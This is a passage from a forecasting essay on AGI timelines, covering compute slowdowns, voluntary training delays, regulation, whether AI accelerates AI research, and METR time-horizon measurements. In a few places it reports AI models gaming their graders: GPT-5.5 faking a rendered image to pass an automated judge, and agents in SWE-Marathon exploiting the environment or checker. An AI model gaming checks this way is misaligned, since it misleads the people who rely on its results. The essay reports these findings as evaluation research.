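| Compute slows to 1.4 times a year, algorithms still gain 3 times | 31% | 31% | 31% | 7% |
| Compute slows to 1.4 times a year, and algorithms slow in proportion | 13% | 13% | 13% | 61% |

The range of twenty is arbitrary, and a forecaster who thought AGI was closer would get higher numbers for the 2030s in every row. The differences between the rows are more informative. If only compute slows, AGI arrives between 2040 and 2060 in most cases, as in the staged forecast. If algorithms slow as well, the most likely outcome is that AGI has not arrived by 2060, and the decades in between would feel much like a plateau. Algorithms would have to improve nearly ninefold a year to cancel out the slowdown.

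Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect the third row. They assume that AI's time horizon *Y*, the length of task it can complete, depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute *E*, and new ideas may become harder to find as they go:

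*Y* = *F*(*AC*) and d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of *A* eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is therefore a fixed multiple of theirs, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

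Their estimates imply that when compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches the trend up to 2025. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year, doubling would take about 28 months.

One part of the model was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line that flattened slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would cause even longer delays.

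Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the trend implies.

Those dates already look too late. Time horizons have recently doubled every four months, although training compute has not grown much faster than before. Compute therefore can't explain the whole improvement, and the model's strict proportionality between the two is doubtful. The spring 2028 date for month-long tasks assumes the recent pace, and it also falls before most of the slowdown.

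The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems doing research could make up for a shortage of chips, which people who hold the fast view consider likely. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The rate at which algorithms improve is also very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37 times.

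### Voluntary delays

Progress could also slow because people decide to slow it. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

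The delay will have much less effect on when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company will have better methods ready when training starts.

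Amodei also proposes a waiting period before developers may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland expects waiting periods to have more effect than the pretraining delay, because they would apply to every new generation of models.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that beats top experts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
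| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide ranges, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Delays this short matter to someone who expects AGI in 2027 or 2028, but they would not noticeably move any stage of the schedule.

Limits on research compute also slow AI progress less than one might expect. In a model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), cutting research compute to a quarter only halves the pace of progress. The model starts when coding is automated and, without a cut, reaches AI that beats top experts about 18 months later. By its equations, making the cut at the start would add eight to nine months. Making it when AI was halfway there would add only about two and a half months, because AI would already be greatly speeding up research.

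### A long agreed pause

Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would have to slow down together. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lifland and colleagues completed in the summer of 2026, describes one version of such a deal. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

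A deal between the United States and China could cover most of the world's AI chips. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. It would be difficult to get both governments to agree and then to check that they comply.

A deal to stop AI progress is the only kind of restraint that could move a whole stage of the schedule. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030, a deal that stopped progress from 2028 to 2043 would delay it to about 2045. The schedule's date would then be correct, but not because the remaining research takes decades, as the schedule assumes. If factories kept making chips during the pause, however, researchers would restart with far more compute, and the delay would be shorter than fifteen years.

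### Laws and regulation

Existing rules are much weaker than a pause. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act impose safety duties on developers, but neither limits how much compute they can use. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments for AI companies, encourages them to let independent evaluators work inside them. These measures could delay a model's release while it is tested, and hospitals or banks could be deterred for longer from using it. They are therefore more likely to slow the second stage, when general-purpose systems spread through industry, than to postpone AGI.

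Amodei's proposals for American legislation go further, including mandatory testing and a power for the government to block training runs that present an unacceptable risk to the public. This power would hardly matter if officials blocked one run in ten years, but it could amount to a pause if they blocked every run until developers could show it was safe.

Governments will probably act more forcefully if AI advances quickly. CFG expects mostly national and regional rules if progress slows, because officials would feel little urgency. Rapid progress could lead to strict international regulation, but governments could also fund military AI to race their rivals. So regulation is more likely to delay AGI if it would otherwise arrive early than if it would otherwise arrive in 2050.

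### A war over Taiwan

The most damaging shock to chip supply would probably be a Chinese attack on Taiwan. CFG cites forecasters who gave a 30% chance of an invasion before 2035. TSMC plans to make 30% of its most advanced chips in Arizona once its factories there are running, so an attack could still stop production of most of these chips.

Existing chips would keep working, and researchers could keep improving algorithms. But new chips would be scarce for years, because a cutting-edge factory takes four or five years to build. If the war began in 2031 and supply took five years to recover, someone who had expected AGI in 2035 might expect it around 2040 instead. Firms would also have fewer chips to run the AI they already had, so routine use across industry could be delayed from 2040 to the mid-2040s.

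If an invasion has a 30% chance of happening and would delay AGI by five years, it adds a year and a half to the expected date. This estimate is probably too high, since an invasion might leave some factories working, and one that came after AGI would not delay it.

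## Whether AI speeds up AI research

A shortage of chips would matter less if AI found ways to do more with existing chips. In research feedback, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. If this feedback is strong, the schedule's later stages could pass within a few years, as the fast view predicts. If it is weak, progress will still depend on how many chips and researchers companies can add, and slower growth in compute after 2030 will delay the later stages.

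Both sides accept that AI already helps its developers. They disagree about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

### A simple model of the feedback

Better algorithms take research labour as well as compute for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggests how much weight to give each in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

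*R* = *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

Here *R* is total research effort, *L* is the combined research labour of people and AI, and *E* is experimental compute. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

Two more relationships close the loop:

*g* ∝ *R* × *A*^(−β) and *L* ∝ *A*^φ

*A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *g* is its growth rate. As in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new symbol, φ, measures how much extra labour AI supplies when algorithms improve. Combining the equations gives:

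*g* ∝ *A*^(0.55φ − β) × *E*^0.45

If experimental compute stays fixed, progress accelerates when 0.55φ is larger than β, because AI then adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. If 0.55φ is smaller, progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better.

Suppose algorithms now take eight months to double in efficiency, close to CFG's estimate, and each doubling makes the next 1.5 times as hard. Ten doublings would make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

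| Growth in labour with each doubling | Weight of labour | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.55 | 1.3 months | 3.2 years |
| 2 times | 0.55 | 10 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 times | 0.55 | 41 months | 17 years |
| 3 times | 0.3 | 16 months | 9.6 years |

The first and last rows assume equally helpful AI, but the last row gives experiments more weight and labour less, so progress slows instead of accelerating. If labour has a weight of 0.55, it must grow about 2.1-fold per doubling to keep progress from slowing, and with a weight of 0.3 it must grow 3.9-fold. Greenblatt's best guess is 0.55, but he finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible.

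Companies will probably keep adding experimental compute. If they do, and the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, the growth rate of *A* settles at 0.45/(β − 0.55φ) times the growth rate of *E*. Even then, with the figures in the third row, algorithms would eventually improve 2.2 times as fast as they would without help from AI.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews with staff, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

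The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
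| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The result across all developers was lower, which METR suggests may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its speed-up, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

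A single unusually good model could also be mistaken for a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this explanation was reasonable when outsiders could see only released models, but fails once METR's data on unreleased ones are added. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user replots the same data and finds that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. That would still be a large acceleration, though smaller than 1.9 times.

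METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

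Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found especially informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had to leave out its reasons for the 80% figure, so readers can examine the speed-up more easily than its cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

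Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress through AI as a warning threshold. METR's separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

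### From METR's figures to 1.7

The factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use in their forecasts covers only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI. Two simple calculations give about the same figure:

- A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, for a total of 1.72.
- If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

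The result depends heavily on both inputs. The first calculation gives a speed-up of 1.2 with the all-developer pace of 1.4 and an AI share of 50%, and 2.4 with the top of METR's interval, 2.8, and a share of 80%. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a forecaster who accepts the lowest of these results has little reason to change any dates.

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires a much larger gain in labour. In Redwood Research's model, about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which extra research labour doesn't speed up. The overall pace is therefore ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓, where *L* is now labour relative to its level without AI. To reach 1.7, *L* would have to be 3.7, equivalent to researchers doing everything, including thinking and meetings, 3.7 times as fast.

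The required gain in labour may be higher. Cotra, who now works at METR but was not part of this project, points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that sustaining a doubled pace of progress would by now need about a tenfold gain in labour.

### How much faster researchers work

Informal polls at Anthropic appear to confirm Cotra's figure. Staff used emoji reactions on Slack to estimate how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the estimate had reached 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

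Caution is warranted because people have misjudged this before. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, but the trial is now hard to repeat. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers no longer want to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who still take part are probably the ones AI helps least.

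People's estimates also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents typically said that AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. People use some of the extra speed on tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates the productivity gain from the amount of code produced rather than from self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under a standard formula, the eightfold increase then makes them 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive.

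The estimate changes little with how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, and to about 2 if AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

Tadepalli thinks the true gain is smaller still, and tests the large self-reports by working out what they imply. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than lose its best models. Tadepalli doubts that staff would agree with either claim. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli calculates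 that both answers imply a gain of only about 1.3 times.

The table puts these estimates into Redwood Research's formula, ignoring the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Estimate | Gain in labour | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey, converted by Tadepalli | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code output | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Required for the AI Futures Project's figure | 3.7 times | 1.7 times |
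| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 2.9 times |

The lowest figure is probably too low for Anthropic. OpenAI's question left out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and it was about a different company. But the acceleration METR measured also began in late 2025, so a comparison with a model from that time is still relevant. Kwa's estimate is for the spring, when Anthropic's models were weaker than in October. A gain of 3.7 times by October is believable, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

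### How much research AI can do alone

Success rates on whole tasks also matter, because a task that AI finishes alone frees a person for other work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents do this. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

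Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

If a researcher's job consisted entirely of two- to four-hour tasks, and AI did 46% of them perfectly without taking any human time, the researcher would finish the job 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). In practice someone has to describe the tasks and find the failures, so the gain on existing work would be smaller. The calculation also leaves out the ideas that agents can try and that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports agent bills of up to $23,000 a day, more than most researchers earn in a day, so OpenAI evidently expects a large return from its heaviest users.

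Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026 it estimated that this share had reached 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure how much of the progress Claude produced. Still, the share grew remarkably fast, and Lifland and colleagues extrapolate that growth to reach one of their 2027 dates.

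People at both companies still make the most important choices. In an earlier *Research acceleration* post (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

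### Other causes of the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute is a separate input. Tadepalli thinks experimental compute explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI labour does. In Redwood Research's model, twice the expected experimental compute would increase overall progress 1.24-fold, even with no help from AI. Anthropic also had a strong reason to add compute, since faster researchers have more ideas to test.

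Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share from 80% to less than half. Under the model's weights, labour contributes 55% of the increase in effort if labour and experimental compute grow by the same factor. AI's share would then be roughly 55% of 80%, or 44%.

One could still reasonably credit AI for the past year's speedup, because the company added compute only after AI had made its researchers more productive. For a forecast, though, it matters more whether the process can repeat. A company can move chips from other work to experiments only until it runs out of chips to move, whereas AI labour can keep growing as models improve.

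Tom Davidson, whose model of research feedback supplied another of the 2027 dates, answered the bottleneck argument ten days before Tadepalli raised it in this form. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links:

- Better AI supplies more research labour.
- More labour produces more total research effort.
- More effort produces better AI.

Davidson thinks METR's results show that the first link is much stronger than expected. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without compute limiting it, which would rule out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck later.

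This answer works only if labour caused the doubling, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson also argues that anyone who accepts the acceleration must believe more strongly in at least one of the links, and that those who doubt the first should put more weight on the third. But the three links assume fixed compute. If Anthropic greatly increased its experimental compute, progress could have accelerated even if every link was as weak as before. A record of Anthropic's experimental compute over the past two years would help a lot to settle the matter, but neither METR nor Anthropic has published one.

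Progress can also speed up because researchers find a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of ability by fitting curves to older results and checking how well they predicted newer ones. Three had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best overall fit. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

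The fourth measure, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, before AI was doing much research, so this acceleration can be explained without research feedback. The acceleration may also have affected METR's comparison, because the earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, includes months from the slower era, and a slow baseline makes recent progress look faster. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

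Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up. Six months before he wrote, its public models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its new Gemini models now compete with them on benchmarks. If access to the best internal AI were decisive, the leaders should have moved further ahead. Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. Its recovery suggests that AI labour is not yet the most important advantage, but it can't show how much each company's research has accelerated, since all three could be speeding up together.

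Tadepalli adds that METR's results provide no evidence on whether an automated AI researcher would lead to AI that outperforms experts in other fields, which is the step sceptics most often dispute. Nobody has answered this objection with data, and METR calls the link between its benchmarks and broader ability uncertain.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

About six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, made the best-known case that the feedback is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that each further gain takes more resources than the last, so companies may need better AI just to maintain the present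 pace.

In the simple model, the ratio 0.55φ/β measures the strength of the loop, which sustains itself when the ratio reaches 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2. Over the long run, feedback of that strength would make algorithms improve only 11% to 25% faster than they would without AI.

METR's results suggest a stronger feedback loop than Naam estimates. An AI-driven 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress means that algorithms are improving about twice as fast, and a lasting doubling would require a ratio of about 0.5. Naam's estimate would then be far too low, but his conclusion could still be right, because the loop would need twice that ratio to run away. One year of data can't show whether it will, because a one-off gain in productivity would produce the same acceleration before fading, and a runaway loop could look much the same in its first year. Naam says that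 he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Whether the ratio is 0.5 or above 1 matters greatly for the schedule after 2030. If the growth of experimental compute fell from fourfold a year to 1.4-fold, as in the earlier illustration, a ratio of 0.5 would mean that algorithmic progress eventually slowed to about a quarter of its peak rate, or half its rate before AI began to help. If AGI had not arrived by then, it could easily take until the 2040s or 2050s. With a ratio above 1, AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if companies stopped adding chips.

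## Whether ability spreads from code and mathematics to other work and to robots

AI research could speed up greatly and still produce systems that excel at programming but are mediocre at everything else. AGI requires AI to match strong professionals in every desk occupation, and HLMI and full automation of labour also require it to do physical work. The dates for all three therefore depend on how well ability carries over from the fields where AI is already strongest.

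### Why checkable answers help

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. Each check takes almost no computing power, so developers can repeat the process millions of times.

A hospital manager's plan to shorten waiting times is much harder to learn from. The results might take a year to appear, nobody can try 100 plans on the same hospital, and waiting times may fall for an unrelated reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as another example.

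Developers can use a second AI to grade work of this kind, but a model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for freelance projects, calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. Training a model against such a judge could teach it to fake more pictures. Still, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an imperfect grader can be useful.

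The mathematics results of 2026 show how far AI can go when a computer can check the work. The first version of the Riemann hypothesis proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and a later one was only 76,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed both.

In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a version in Lean. The conjecture is about problems whose best answer is impractical to find, so people settle for a good one. An example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as finding the best answer. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist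 who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Few researchers expected results this deep so soon, and the results make it hard to argue that AI lacks originality. But they come from mathematics, which has the most reliable way of checking answers, so they are weak evidence of how well AI could manage a hospital.

### How METR measures time horizons

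The most widely used measure of AI progress also relies on checkable tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

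An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success *P* to the human time *t*, which can be written as:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which *P* is 0.8. Both horizons measure task length by how long people take, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The success rate at the 50% horizon is an average across tasks. Near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

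The 80% horizon of about three hours cited earlier belongs to a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Less than three weeks earlier, the best figure had been 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Mythos's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Those two values give a *k* of about 0.84, and the same curve puts the 99% horizon at only about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the four-minute figure only illustrates how much the required reliability matters.

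The estimated doubling time depends on the period.

| Models included | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days |

These figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which in January enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. By May, even the larger set had too few long tasks to measure Mythos precisely. Only five tasks took people 16 hours or longer, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, and the 95% interval for Mythos's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

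With so few hard tasks left, the analyst's choices matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) had predicted 50% success on week-long tasks around December by extending the trend from models released up to April, so the trend has held up well so far.

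### From three hours to a work-year

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours measured in spring 2026. The horizon would have to double about 9.3 times to reach a work-year. AI would get there in mid-2029 if each doubling took four months, and in late 2031 if each took seven.

The starting point may be too high, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's measure to September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

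| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success on METR's tasks: 3.1 hours | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 80% success on OpenAI's own work: 12 minutes | 13.3 | Early 2031 | Mid-2034 |
| 99% success on METR's tasks: 4 minutes | 14.8 | Spring 2031 | Early 2035 |

Even the latest of these dates is early 2035. The second row could be much too early, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. But the 12-minute figure may understate what AI can do. Naam discusses the criticism that some of the assigned tasks were impossible. If a quarter of them were, no AI could reach 80%. OpenAI's agents also completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on real work must be around two hours.

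Errors in the measured horizon matter less than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that shifts the work-year date by about five months. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

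A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Crossing this easy stretch could explain some of the rapid growth in 2024. But the horizon also rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than five with Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is a doubling every 3.7 months entirely above the easy stretch.

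Growth could also speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes the common argument that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months too. A reader replied that junior developers who can build a major feature with little supervision can't automatically lead a project with a million lines of code. The comparison is fair, although junior developers do eventually learn to lead such projects.

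### What a long horizon leaves out

METR warns that a long horizon would not mean AI could do every job. Its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project could do in two hours. An employee who has worked on the same code for three years could do many of them faster, and spends much of the day on things METR can't score automatically, such as finding out what a client wants. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

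METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter than programming's would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about two to four years if its horizon grew at the same pace. The schedule's mid-century AGI date is right only if the slowest fields improve much more slowly than programming or depend on abilities that METR's measure doesn't capture.

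Ordinary computer use may be one of these fields. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long workflows that required reading the screen and operating programs. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were also easy for agents and 44% were hard. Short tasks were often hard for agents because they required seeing and clicking, but on longer tasks, difficulty for agents broadly matched difficulty for people.

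Agents are also weak at very long projects. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 long software and technical tasks. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of them, and in 13.8% of attempts an agent tried to exploit the environment or the checker instead of doing the work. An employer who gave such an agent a month-long project would need to check more than the final test results.

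METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, judgement is improving too, though from a lower level.

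### Tests of professional and remote work

Three recent tests cover ordinary desk work more directly. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the tests' designs and the best scores in February 2026.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio |
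| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judges | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI with a marking guide | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GPT-5.2's results vary widely with the test. Its Pro version matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval tasks, but GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects to a standard a client would accept. GDPval tasks come with all the necessary information and mostly involve producing documents. Remote Labor Index projects are real commissions. One of them, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, took a freelancer 60 hours.

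The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the test came out. Less than eight months later, by mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, from the 218 projects evaluators could judge before the US government restricted access to the model. If the odds of success kept growing at the rate they did between the 2.5% and 15.8% scores, AI would reach 90% about 16 months later.

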